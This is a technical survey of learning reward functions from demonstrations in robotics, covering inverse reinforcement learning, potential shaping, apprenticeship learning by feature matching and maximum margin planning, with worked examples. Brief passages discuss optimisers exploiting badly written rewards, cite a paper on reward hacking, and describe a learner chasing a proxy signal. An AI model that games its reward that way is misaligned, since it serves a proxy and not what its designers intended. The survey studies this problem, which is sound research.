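# Learning reward functions from demonstrations in robotics: from apprenticeship learning to adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

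## Rewards, demonstrations and the inverse problem

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function, a rule that scores states or actions, from an expert's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Control engineers call the inverse problem inverse optimal control, and they usually speak of a cost function, which is a reward function with the sign reversed.

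Roboticists took up the problem because rewards are hard to write. Driving well involves speed, comfort, distance to other cars and much else, and most drivers could not put numbers on the trade-offs. An optimiser may also exploit a badly written reward in ways its author never intended, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. It is often easier to record a demonstration, which is the sequence of states, and usually actions, that an expert produces while doing the task. Apprenticeship learning (2004), guided cost learning (2016) and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (2017) all turn demonstrations into a reward and train a policy with it. Researchers hope the reward will still produce the right behaviour after the robot, the task or the surroundings change. Whether it does depends partly on how much we can infer about a reward from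 behaviour.

### A three-state task

Most of this work describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics p(s′ | s, a), a reward function r(s, a) and a discount factor γ. The dynamics give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′; "Markov" means that this probability does not depend on earlier states or actions. The discount factor, typically a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

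In a simple example, a small wheeled robot has to reach its charger. It can be in the hall, in the doorway or on the charger, and it has two commands, drive and wait. Driving moves it from the hall to the doorway and from the doorway to the charger. Waiting leaves it where it is, and on the charger neither command moves it. The reward is −1 for every step in the hall or the doorway and 0 on the charger, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

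A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The value V(s) of a state under a policy is the average return from that state onwards, and Q(s, a) is the average return if the robot first takes action a and then follows the policy:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over next states s′.

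The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. An optimal policy has the highest achievable value in every state, and V* and Q* denote its value functions.

The robot's optimal policy is to drive. Calculated backwards from the charger, V* is 0 on the charger, −1 in the doorway, and −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9 in the hall. Waiting once in the hall before driving gives a return of −1 + 0.9 × (−1.9) = −2.71, so waiting there has an advantage of −0.81. Waiting once in the doorway has an advantage of −0.9. Driving has an advantage of zero in both places. A policy is optimal when the actions it takes have zero advantage and all other actions have an advantage of zero or less.

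### Copying the actions

The most direct use of demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which does not learn a reward function. The engineer collects pairs of states and expert actions, then trains a model, such as a neural network, to reduce a loss that measures how far its actions are from the expert's. This is ordinary supervised learning, and it is popular because it is simple and often works.

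Supervised learning, however, assumes that test examples resemble the training examples, but a cloned policy's own actions determine which states it meets. A small steering error puts the robot slightly off the expert's path, where it has fewer examples and so makes larger errors. Gammelli and colleagues call this covariate shift. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of straying at each step and no examples of how to recover. The chance that it is still on the demonstrated path after a hundred steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

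DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, is a good remedy if the expert stays available. The robot runs its current policy, the expert labels each state the robot visited with the correct action, and the engineer adds these labels to the data and retrains the policy. After several rounds, the training data cover the states the robot actually reaches. Other methods call on the expert only when the policy's confidence estimate falls below a threshold.

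Neither remedy handles a change in the environment after training. Suppose a technician swaps two wires on the charging robot, so that the drive command holds it still and the wait command moves it. The cloned policy keeps issuing "drive" in the hall and never moves. A robot that has the reward and can plan again under the new dynamics reaches the charger in two steps. Gammelli and colleagues give a more realistic example, in which a robot must cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. A clone learns to turn right at a particular junction but has no guidance at junctions the expert never visited. A robot that has inferred a preference for fast roads with few stop signs can use that preference to choose new routes.

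The claim motivating this line of work is therefore that a reward describes a task more succinctly than a policy does and transfers better to new settings. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that even a change in the noise of the dynamics is likely to make a learned policy unusable while leaving the reward as transferable as before, and that new states only require extending the reward to them. This argument is persuasive for the expert's true reward, but the reward an algorithm infers from demonstrations might be a different function.

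### From Kalman to Ng and Russell

The inverse question is older than robot learning. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked which performance criteria make a given control law optimal. Obermayer and Muckler (1965) describe his answer and the assumptions it requires in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA. Kalman's analysis assumes a linear system with constant coefficients, a constant linear control law, a quadratic criterion and a single control variable. It also assumes that every state variable can be measured and that the system is completely controllable and observable. Kalman showed that under these conditions an optimal control law is always stable, and that a law is optimal if and only if feedback reduces the effect of variations in the system's components.

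Obermayer and Muckler wanted to apply this to people, to find out what a human operator at the controls is optimising, if anything. They took published mathematical models of human operators and computed the weights that would make each model optimal. The data were inconclusive, though some trends fitted the idea of an optimising operator. They also saw a weakness in the method, since any control system, even an unstable one, counts as optimal if the loss function can be chosen freely.

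Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, brought the problem to machine learning. One use he suggested was modelling human and animal behaviour, where the reward is hard to specify by hand. By then, economists following John Rust's 1987 work were already inferring utility functions from recorded choices. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the economists' standard model and a widely used probabilistic form of IRL are the same model when their normalisations match.

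Two years after Russell's abstract came the paper that gave IRL its mathematical footing. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives their condition in a few lines. Let the reward R(s) depend on the state alone, and write a₁ for whatever action the expert takes in each state. The immediate reward is then the same for every action, so a₁ is optimal exactly when it leads, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. If P₁ is the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's actions, the values satisfy V = R + γP₁V, and so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R. Substituting this gives, for every other action a with transition matrix Pₐ,

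(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every state.

These are linear inequalities in the unknown rewards. For the charging robot, after a demonstration of driving all the way, they come down to two:

- R(charger) ≥ R(doorway)
- R(hall) ≤ 0.1 × R(doorway) + 0.9 × R(charger)

An observer can infer nothing more about this reward from an optimal demonstration, even if they know the dynamics perfectly and see the expert's action in every state.

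### Too many rewards fit

The true reward, (−1, −1, 0) for the hall, doorway and charger respectively, satisfies both inequalities. So does (0, 0, 0), because if every reward is zero, all policies have the same return and are optimal, including the expert's. A constant reward has the same effect. The literature calls IRL ill-posed because the data are consistent with more than one reward function, including the trivial one that is zero everywhere.

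More data of the same kind would not help. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) points out that even exact knowledge of the expert's policy leaves more than one reward possible, and it uses the now standard name "feasible set" for all the rewards consistent with that policy. Normalising the reward removes some of the ambiguity. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) requires the rewards of all state-action pairs to be non-negative and to sum to one, which fixes the scale and excludes the zero reward. The uniform reward still meets these constraints and is as uninformative as the zero reward.

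Obermayer and Muckler also noticed the converse problem, that any policy is optimal under some reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves this for any environment by giving zero reward to the actions the policy takes and a negative reward to all others. An IRL algorithm with a flexible enough reward can therefore explain the behaviour of a competent expert, a careless one or a broken machine equally well, so a good fit is not evidence that the demonstrator was pursuing the inferred goal.

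To choose within the set, Ng and Russell proposed the reward that most sharply separates the expert's policy from its competitors. Their method caps the size of the rewards and maximises the gap in next-state value between the expert's action and the best alternative, summed over states. They also subtracted a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, which pushes the reward towards zero in all but a few states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. The resulting problem is a linear programme, so it takes little computation to solve.

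For the charging robot, with rewards capped between −1 and 1, the problem can be solved by hand. For λ below 0.9, the solution is (−1, −1, 1). For λ between 1 and 1.9, it is (0, 0, 1), which rewards only being on the charger and is probably how a person would describe the task. Above 1.9, the penalty is large enough that the solution is zero everywhere. All three solutions are consistent with the demonstration, and which one is returned depends on the engineer's choice of λ.

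### Potential shaping

One part of the ambiguity has an exact form, which came out of work on the forward problem. Engineers often add extra rewards to guide a learner towards a distant goal, a practice they call shaping. It can go wrong. Give the charging robot a bonus of 2 for every step that ends in the doorway, and waiting there earns −1 + 2 = 1 per step indefinitely, so the optimal policy is now to park in the doorway. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of shaping to bonuses that lack a particular structure. The safe structure uses a potential Φ, which is any function that assigns a number to each state:

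r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

At each step, the robot's reward increases by the discounted potential of the state it enters and decreases by the potential of the state it leaves. Over a whole run, these terms cancel in pairs. Once both are discounted, the −Φ(s₁) from the second step cancels the Φ(s₁) from the first, and so on, leaving only −Φ(s₀), the negative of the starting state's potential. Every policy's return from a given start therefore shifts by the same amount, so the policies' ranking doesn't change. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* prove the same result from the Bellman equation, showing that the new Q* equals the old Q* minus Φ(s).

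To check this on the robot, choose a deliberately misleading potential: 10 in the doorway and 0 elsewhere.

| State and command | Original reward | Shaping term | New reward | Old Q* | New Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, drive | −1 | +9 | 8 | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| Hall, wait | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2.71 | −2.71 |
| Doorway, drive | −1 | −10 | −11 | −1 | −11 |
| Doorway, wait | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1.9 | −11.9 |
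| Charger, either | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The immediate reward for leaving the doorway is now −11, against −2 for waiting. But waiting only delays the penalty for leaving, and the robot loses 2 at each step it waits. Driving is still better by 0.9 in the doorway and by 0.81 in the hall, the same margins as before.

Ng, Harada and Russell also show that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, potential shaping is the only change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy in every MDP. Any other change may make a suboptimal policy look best unless one assumes more about the MDP. According to the notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had a result in 1975 similar to the paper's other finding, that potential shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Roboticists seem not to rely on this guarantee much. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated running humanoid,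 observes that most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have used simpler bonuses without it.

For the inverse problem the theorem is bad news. If shaping never changes the optimal policy, nobody who watches an optimal policy can tell the original reward from a shaped one. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an explicit formula for the feasible set in tasks of fixed length. In discounted form, every reward that fits the expert is

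r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − C(s, a),

where V is any function of the state, and C is zero for actions the expert takes and zero or positive for the rest. The terms in V are potential shaping with Φ = −V, averaged over next states. What remains is a penalty for doing what the expert did not do, of unknown size. The average is over the old dynamics, and if the dynamics change these terms need not cancel any longer, a difficulty that adversarial inverse reinforcement learning took on in 2017.

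### Matching, recovery and transfer

Because demonstrations leave the reward so ambiguous, it matters which of three goals a method has. The least demanding is to match the expert, which means finding a policy that does as well as the expert's, under the expert's own reward, in the setting of the demonstrations. A method can do this without finding the right reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, guarantee performance close to the expert's but acknowledge that their algorithm may never find the expert's reward. The second goal, recovery, is to find the reward itself, up to some stated ambiguity such as scale or shaping. The third, transfer, is to learn a reward that can be used to train a policy from scratch in a changed setting and have it do well under the true reward.

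In the charging robot example, a reward can match the expert and transfer well even though it is a poor recovery of the true reward. Suppose an algorithm returns the reward (−5, 2.9, 3), which satisfies both of the inequalities above. Its optimal policy in the original building is to drive to the charger, which matches the expert perfectly. The recovery is poor because this reward makes the doorway almost as good as the charger. The reward still transfers when the wires are swapped, and the retrained robot reaches the charger in two steps.

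Suppose the wires are back and the door sill is slippery, so that driving from the doorway ends on the charger half the time and back in the hall the other half. Under the true reward, the robot should keep trying. But under the learned reward, waiting in the doorway forever is worth 29, while trying the sill once and then returning to wait is worth at most 25.9, so the retrained robot stops in the doorway and never charges. The cloned policy always drives, so it eventually reaches the charger.

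## Apprenticeship learning by matching features (2004)

The charging robot stopped in the doorway because its learned reward was wrong, even though it fitted the demonstration. In 2004 Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, both then at Stanford, found a way for a learner to perform as well as an expert without identifying the correct reward.

Abbeel and Ng used highway driving as their main example. In 1997 Atkeson and Schaal had taught a robot arm by penalising it for straying from a demonstrated path, but that method would be little use on a highway, where the traffic is different every time.

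### Feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng assume that a designer can list the things the reward depends on, even if nobody can say how much each one matters. These are the features, k functions of the state, each with a value between 0 and 1. For driving, one feature might be 1 when the car has just hit another and 0 otherwise, and another might be 1 when the car is in the middle lane. The true reward is a weighted sum of the features,

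R*(s) = w* · φ(s),

where φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s and the weights w* are unknown. The absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, which only fixes the scale. The method also needs a reinforcement learning algorithm that can find the optimal policy for any given weights, so the designer must have a model or a simulator of the robot's surroundings. The expert does not have to be optimal.

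The feature expectations of a policy, μ(π), are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy accumulates on average:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

The charging robot example can have one feature for each of its three places, equal to 1 when the robot is there and 0 otherwise. If the robot drives from the hall, it spends one step in the hall, one in the doorway and the rest on the charger. With γ = 0.9, the feature expectations are (1, 0.9, 8.1). Weighting these by the rewards (−1, −1, 0) gives −1.9, the value of the hall calculated earlier. For any policy and any weights, the average return is the weighted sum of the policy's feature expectations, w · μ(π), because the reward is the same weighted sum of the features.

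Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore earn equal returns, whatever the weights. If the feature expectations nearly match, so do the returns. Write μ_E for the expert's feature expectations, and suppose that μ(π) lies within a distance ε of them. Then

|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths. The second step holds because a vector has length at most 1 if the absolute values of its entries add up to at most 1.

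This bound holds for every admissible weight vector, including the true one. A policy that matches the expert's features therefore performs about as well as the expert, even if the true weights are never identified. Gammelli and colleagues still teach the problem as finding a policy whose feature expectations are close to the expert's.

If the true reward includes something the feature list leaves out, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest error this causes in any state. Giving every state-action pair its own feature makes any reward expressible, but matching the expert then requires reproducing how often the expert takes each action in each state. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, point out that features like these carry essentially no information about which policies are better than others.

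### The max-margin algorithm

Abbeel and Ng gave two algorithms for finding a policy whose feature expectations match the expert's. Both build up a list of policies, and each new policy is optimal for a new guess at the reward. The first, which they call the max-margin method, works as follows.

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations, exactly or by simulation.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest possible margin t.
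3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Run reinforcement learning with the reward w · φ(s) to get the optimal policy for those weights.
5. Compute the new policy's feature expectations, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is the inverse reinforcement learning step, a guess at a reward that the expert might be maximising and on which the learner's policies so far do worse. Like Ng and Russell's method of 2000, it looks for the reward that best separates the expert from its competitors. But the limit on the length of w is quadratic, so a linear programme no longer suffices. The same problem is solved by a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points with the widest possible gap. Here one group is the expert's feature expectations and the other is those of the learner's policies.

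When the algorithm stops, there are no admissible weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by more than ε. So whatever the true weights are, at least one listed policy does nearly as well as the expert or better, but the algorithm does not identify which one. Abbeel and Ng offer two ways to finish. The designer can look through the policies and pick an acceptable one, and a result from convex geometry cuts the number worth examining to at most k + 1. Alternatively, a computer can find the weighted average of the listed feature expectations that is closest to μ_E, and use the averaging weights as the probabilities of choosing each policy. The robot draws one policy at random at the start of each run and follows it throughout. Averaged over runs, this mixture has the feature expectations of the weighted average, so the ε bound applies to it without any human choice.

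### The projection algorithm, worked by hand

The second algorithm, the projection method, replaces the optimisation in step 2 with simple arithmetic. It keeps a running average μ̄ of the feature expectations found so far. After each new policy, it moves μ̄ along the straight line towards that policy's feature expectations and stops at the point nearest to μ_E. The next weights are w = μ_E − μ̄, and t is the length of w.

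A small example shows what the weights do. Each day, an office robot stays in its bay, delivers to the kitchen or delivers to the laboratory. The first feature is 1 for a kitchen delivery and the second is 1 for a laboratory delivery, so the three policies have feature expectations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The expert went to the kitchen on 60% of days and to the laboratory on 40%, so its feature expectations are (0.6, 0.4). The algorithm starts from the policy of staying in the bay.

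| Round | Weights w | Distance to expert | Best policy for w | New average μ̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.60, 0.40) | 0.72 | Kitchen | (0.60, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 0.40) | 0.40 | Laboratory | (0.42, 0.29) |
| 3 | (0.18, 0.11) | 0.21 | Kitchen | (0.52, 0.24) |
| 4 | (0.08, 0.16) | 0.17 | Laboratory | (0.47, 0.31) |

In round 1 the kitchen scores 0.6 and the laboratory 0.4, so reinforcement learning returns the kitchen policy. The point nearest the expert on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 0) is (0.6, 0). This leaves a gap only in the second feature, so the round 2 reward is for laboratory deliveries alone. After that the weights keep swinging between the two, because they are set by the gap between the expert and the current average, which changes as the average changes.

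None of the three policies matches the expert, but a 60/40 mixture of the kitchen and laboratory policies matches exactly. The final averaging step finds this mixture after round 2, once both policies are on the list. The max-margin method would stop there, because the distance it measures, from the expert to the best mixture of the policies on its list, is now zero.

The projection method's running average approaches the expert's feature expectations slowly. After four rounds, 21% of its weight is still on the useless policy it started with. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019) explain that the projection method is a case of an optimisation algorithm that Frank and Wolfe published in 1956, which converges slowly when its target lies on the boundary of the attainable region. An optimal expert's feature expectations always lie on that boundary,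 as (0.6, 0.4) does here. Zahavy and colleagues add "away steps", which remove weight from policies that turned out not to help. The number of rounds then grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, and the modified method was clearly faster in their tests on a small grid and a driving simulator.

Syed, Bowling and Schapire proved in 2008 that a single randomised policy can always replace a mixture from which one policy is drawn per run. In each state, this policy takes each action in proportion to the discounted number of times the mixture takes that action there, and its average return is the same as the mixture's. They also recast the whole search as a single linear programme, which ran up to a hundred times faster than an earlier iterative method.

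### How many rounds and how many demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng prove two theorems, which hold for both algorithms. According to the first, the algorithm stops after at most

n = O( k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) ) )

rounds. The proof shows that each round shortens the distance to the expert by at least a fixed factor for as long as the distance exceeds ε.

The second theorem deals with the fact that nobody knows μ_E exactly and must estimate it from recorded runs. To end up within ε of the expert's performance with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

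m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

demonstrations. The argument splits the permitted error in half, one half for stopping early and the other for the estimate. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of m independent runs can stray from the true mean of one feature. Adding up the chances of failure over all k features gives the log(2k/δ) term. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of demonstrations.

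Neither bound grows with the number of states, which is reassuring, but both are very large. Suppose there are 15 features and the discount factor is 0.99, so that returns can reach 100, and an error of 10 is acceptable at 95% confidence. Then ε(1 − γ) is 0.1, and the bound on demonstrations is 3,000 × log 600, or about 19,000. With the same numbers, the explicit formula in the proof of the first theorem gives a bound of about 11,000 rounds. Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, which also had 15 features, used one two-minute demonstration and 30 rounds.

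The theorems give a number of demonstrations that is sufficient in the worst case, so the method can work with far fewer without contradicting them. A two-minute drive also passes through many traffic situations, so its feature averages are probably more stable than the number of whole drives suggests. Still, the guarantee did not cover the driving experiment, so the method's success there has to be judged from the results.

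### Gridworlds and driving styles

The first experiments were on grids of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions. Each region had one feature, and about one region in ten had a positive reward of random size. The robot could try to move in four directions, but 30% of attempts failed and moved it in a random direction. The expert followed the optimal policy.

When the expert's feature expectations were known exactly, the max-margin and projection methods converged at similar speeds over 30 rounds, and the projection method did slightly better. However, *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) shows that the max-margin method is equivalent to a variant of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm that has a faster guaranteed convergence rate because it re-optimises all the mixing weights in every round.

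Abbeel and Ng then varied the number of demonstrations and compared their inverse reinforcement learning method with three simpler ones. The first copied the expert's action in any state the expert had visited and acted at random elsewhere. The other two learned one rule per region, either the expert's most frequent action there or the expert's mix of actions. Their method came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the copying method needed. The two regional methods never reached the expert's performance, because no rule of that kind can match it. Their method needed even fewer demonstrations when Abbeel and Ng specified which regions had non-zero rewards.

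The comparison is a fair illustration of why a compact reward helps, but the conditions favored the algorithm. It had the exact dynamics, which the three other methods did not use, and its features were exactly those in the true reward. Abbeel and Ng also scored it by the best of the policies it returned, and identifying that policy requires the true reward. Training and testing used the same grid, so the experiment did not test transfer.

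The driving experiment used a simulated highway on which the learner's car travels at 25 metres per second, faster than all the others. It can steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side, and since its speed is fixed, it sometimes has to leave the road to avoid a crash. Five features recorded the car's lateral position and ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately terrible:

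- Nice: avoid collisions above all, then prefer the right lane to the middle, the middle to the left, and any lane to driving off the road.
- Nasty: hit as many cars as possible.
- Right lane nice: stay in the right lane, but leave the road to avoid cars.
- Right lane nasty: drive off the road on the right, and come back to hit cars in the right lane.
- Middle lane: stay in the middle and ignore everyone else.

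The next table gives some feature expectations for the human driver and the learned policy, as percentages, along with the learned weight on collisions. The lane figures for each style add up to 100%, so they can be read roughly as shares of driving time.

| Style | Collision, driver / learned | Middle lane | Right lane | Off road, right | Collision weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0 / 0.01 | 20.3 / 22.9 | 59.8 / 60.4 | 6.6 / 7.6 | −0.077 |
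| Nasty | 11.7 / 13.3 | 46.7 / 32.0 | 47.0 / 57.6 | 0 / 0 | +0.234 |
| Right lane nice | 0 / 0 | 0.3 / 0 | 70.6 / 74.5 | 29.1 / 25.5 | −0.106 |
| Right lane nasty | 6.0 / 5.7 | 0.3 / 0 | 29.1 / 26.7 | 70.6 / 73.3 | +0.108 |
| Middle lane | 6.0 / 5.4 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | +0.009 |

The match is close in most rows. It is worst for the nasty style, where the learned policy spends 15 percentage points less time in the middle lane than the driver did and hits slightly more cars. Abbeel and Ng judged that the algorithm reproduced every style, but they could only judge this qualitatively because nobody had written down a true reward for any of the styles. After the 30 rounds, they also chose each policy by inspection, knowing which style it was meant to imitate. The experiment therefore shows that the list of policies contained a good imitation each time, which is a weaker result than an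 algorithm producing one unaided.

### Performance without the reward

Abbeel and Ng guarantee the performance of the policies but say they have no guarantee for the learned weights. They remark that the driving weights mostly make intuitive sense, and the signs of the collision weights do. The lane weights are less convincing. The nice driver was supposed to prefer the middle lane to the left, yet the learned weights are almost equal, at 0.0078 for the middle and 0.0077 for the left. The middle-lane driver had no stated preference between the other two lanes, but the weights are −0.28 for the left and −0.51 for the right.

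The office robot shows why one should not expect better. Under the round 1 weights, (0.6, 0.4), the expert scores 0.52, while going to the kitchen every day scores 0.6. In every round of the table, some policy necessarily beats the expert under that round's reward, because the algorithm makes progress by finding such policies. No fixed reward can single out the 60/40 mixture, because any reward that makes it optimal makes at least one simpler policy equally good. In their 2021 paper, Zahavy and colleagues prove more generally that, for some goals defined by how often a policy visits each state and action, no fixed reward has exactly the desired policies as its optimal policies.

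This matters when the setting changes. Suppose the office values both deliveries equally, and the laboratory closes for a month. If an engineer retrains the robot on the round 2 weights, (0, 0.4), a kitchen delivery brings no reward, and staying in the bay is just as good. The round 1 weights would send the robot to the kitchen every day, as the office wants, but the theory gives no reason to prefer them. The engineer could instead rerun the matching algorithm in the changed building. But the robot can no longer match the expert's (0.6, 0.4). The closest it can get is (0.6, 0), by going to the kitchen on 60% of days and doing nothing on the rest. Feature expectations describe what the expert achieved under the old dynamics, so matching them can be the wrong aim under new ones.

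Abbeel and Ng showed that a learner can match the expert's performance, given known features and a solver for the forward problem. They did not claim to recover the expert's reward, and they did not test whether the learned reward transfers. Two years later, maximum margin planning returned the focus to the reward, searching for one whose optimal policy resembles the expert's.

### Beating the expert

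Matching has another drawback, which is that the learner copies a poor expert as faithfully as a good one. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), note that the bound is two-sided: the apprentice does almost as well as the expert "but also almost as badly". They set up the problem as a game between two players. The apprentice picks a mixture of policies ψ, and an adversary then picks the weights that make the apprentice look worst compared with the expert:

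v* = max over ψ, min over w, of w · μ(ψ) − w · μ_E.

They also assume that the designer knows the sign of every feature. The weights are then nonnegative and add up to 1, so more of any feature is never worse.

The value v* of this game is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value is the same if the adversary chooses first, and the optimal policy for any fixed weights does at least as well as the expert. If some mixture beats the expert on every feature, v* is positive, and the apprentice does better than the expert under any weights the adversary could choose.

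Suppose the office robot's expert is lazy, going to the kitchen on 30% of days, going to the laboratory on 20%, and staying in the bay on the remaining 50%. The 2004 algorithms would reproduce these frequencies, including the idle days. If the designer knows that both kinds of delivery are good, the solution of the game is to deliver every day, going to the kitchen on 55% of days and to the laboratory on 45%. This beats the expert by 0.25 on each feature, and therefore by the same amount under any admissible weights.

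Syed and Schapire solve the game with a multiplicative weights algorithm. It starts with equal weights on all the features. In each round, it finds the optimal policy for the current weights, then increases the relative weight of features on which this policy lags behind the expert. At the end, it returns an equal mixture of all the policies. Each round takes about as much computation as a round of the projection method, but the theoretical bound on the number of rounds grows with log k instead of k log k. Their bound on the number of demonstrations also grows only with log k. For the 15-feature case above, it is about 11,500, ignoring approximation errors. They believed that the smaller bound on demonstrations also applies to the projection method.

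They compared the two methods in a small driving simulator, with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove fast and did not care about collisions, hitting cars 1.1 times per second. The projection method copied this exactly, while the game-theoretic method drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. A second expert drove slowly and tried to crash and leave the road. The projection method copied this too, with 2.23 collisions per second, while the game-theoretic method drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road.

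Syed and Schapire also ran their method without an expert, setting μ_E to zero, and again got medium speed, no collisions and no driving off the road. So on these measures the bad expert's demonstrations added nothing, and the good driving came from the designer's knowledge of which features are desirable. The theory also shows that improving on the expert depends on this knowledge. A designer who is unsure of a feature's sign can include both the feature and its negative, but if every feature is paired with its negative, v* is zero and the method goes back to copying the expert.

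### The reward as a classifier

In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano instead interprets the 2004 algorithm's learned "reward" as a classifier for expert-like behaviour. In each round, the support vector machine in step 2 learns to distinguish the expert from every policy found so far, and reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that the classifier will label as the expert. Christiano thinks both names are reasonable but prefers "classifier" because it is less loaded. This interpretation also explains why the algorithm keeps its old policies. If each classifier had to separate the expert only from the latest policy, the classifiers and policies could cycle indefinitely.

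He concludes that the method will never do better than the expert, and that it will copy every quirk of the demonstration that a linear function of the features can detect. The first conclusion holds for the mixture, up to ε, but a designer who picks a policy from the list by hand may well find one that beats the expert. For example, going to the kitchen every day would beat the expert if only kitchen deliveries mattered.

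Christiano worries mainly about a learner that cannot do everything the expert does, a case Abbeel and Ng exclude by assuming a perfect solver. In his example, a person playing a video game sometimes collects a star, and the learner cannot learn to do this. Collecting a star is then a reliable sign of a human player, so the classifier rewards it. The learner may chase stars and score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score by playing in its own way. Christiano suggests that the expert inspect the classifier and then change the demonstration, in this case by no longer collecting stars.

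In *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, Christiano distinguishes a conservative version of the problem from a liberal one. The conservative learner tries to do at least as well as the expert under every preference in some large class, which in effect forces it to imitate the expert closely. The liberal learner tries to infer what the expert wants, and may then behave quite differently. Abbeel and Ng's algorithms are conservative, but learning a reward that is useful in a new environment requires a liberal approach. Christiano also suggested replacing the support vector machine with neural networks. This approach became central to the field in 2016, when the classifier was called a discriminator.

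## Margins, probabilities and the first robots (2006 to 2010)

Feature matching gave good policies, but there was little reason to trust its reward weights, and people who built outdoor robots needed those weights. Their software usually had a perception system that turned camera and laser data into features of the ground, such as slope and vegetation, and a planner that used a map of costs to find the lowest-cost path. An engineer set each feature's cost by hand, watched the robot drive, and adjusted the numbers. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) learned the costs from demonstrated paths instead.

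### Maximum margin planning

A training example in this method is a map with feature values for every cell, together with an expert's path across it. The cost of a path is w · f, where f is the total of each feature along the path and w is the list of unknown weights. The algorithm looks for weights that make the expert's path cheaper than every alternative, by a margin that depends on the alternative:

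cost(expert's path) ≤ cost(other path) − loss(other path)

The loss measures how far the other path departs from the demonstration. A simple choice is the number of cells that path visits that the expert did not. The path's total cost must then exceed the expert's by at least 1 for each such cell. Ratliff and colleagues got somewhat better results when they smoothed the loss so that nearby paths counted as almost correct.

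Multiplying all the weights by a large number would widen every gap, so the method uses the smallest weights that meet the constraints. It also allows a demonstration to violate its constraint, with a penalty, because real demonstrations are rarely consistent with one another.

There are too many paths to check one by one, but the learner only has to check the one that violates the constraint most. To find it, the learner lowers the cost of every cell off the expert's path by that cell's loss and runs an ordinary planner. It then raises the cost of features that appear more in the planner's path, lowers the cost of those that appear more in the expert's path, and plans again.

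Suppose an expert drives a robot around a lawn on 10 cells of road, when it could have crossed 6 cells of grass. Every cell costs 1 at the start, and the learner changes each cost by 0.02 times the difference in cell counts. The discount of 1 makes the grass free, so the planner crosses the lawn. The road cost falls by 0.2 to 0.8, and the grass cost rises by 0.12 to 1.12. After two updates, the road route costs 6 and the grass route 7.44, so a planner using the plain costs would already copy the expert. The gap is still smaller than the required 6, however, and the learner continues. After four updates the routes cost 2 and 8.88, and it can stop. (This leaves out the pressure towards small weights.)

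The method works with any fast planner, including A*, the standard search algorithm for paths on maps, provided that the costs stay positive. Ratliff and colleagues proved that with small constant steps the weights quickly reach a region around the best solution, and that with shrinking steps they converge to the solution, but more slowly.

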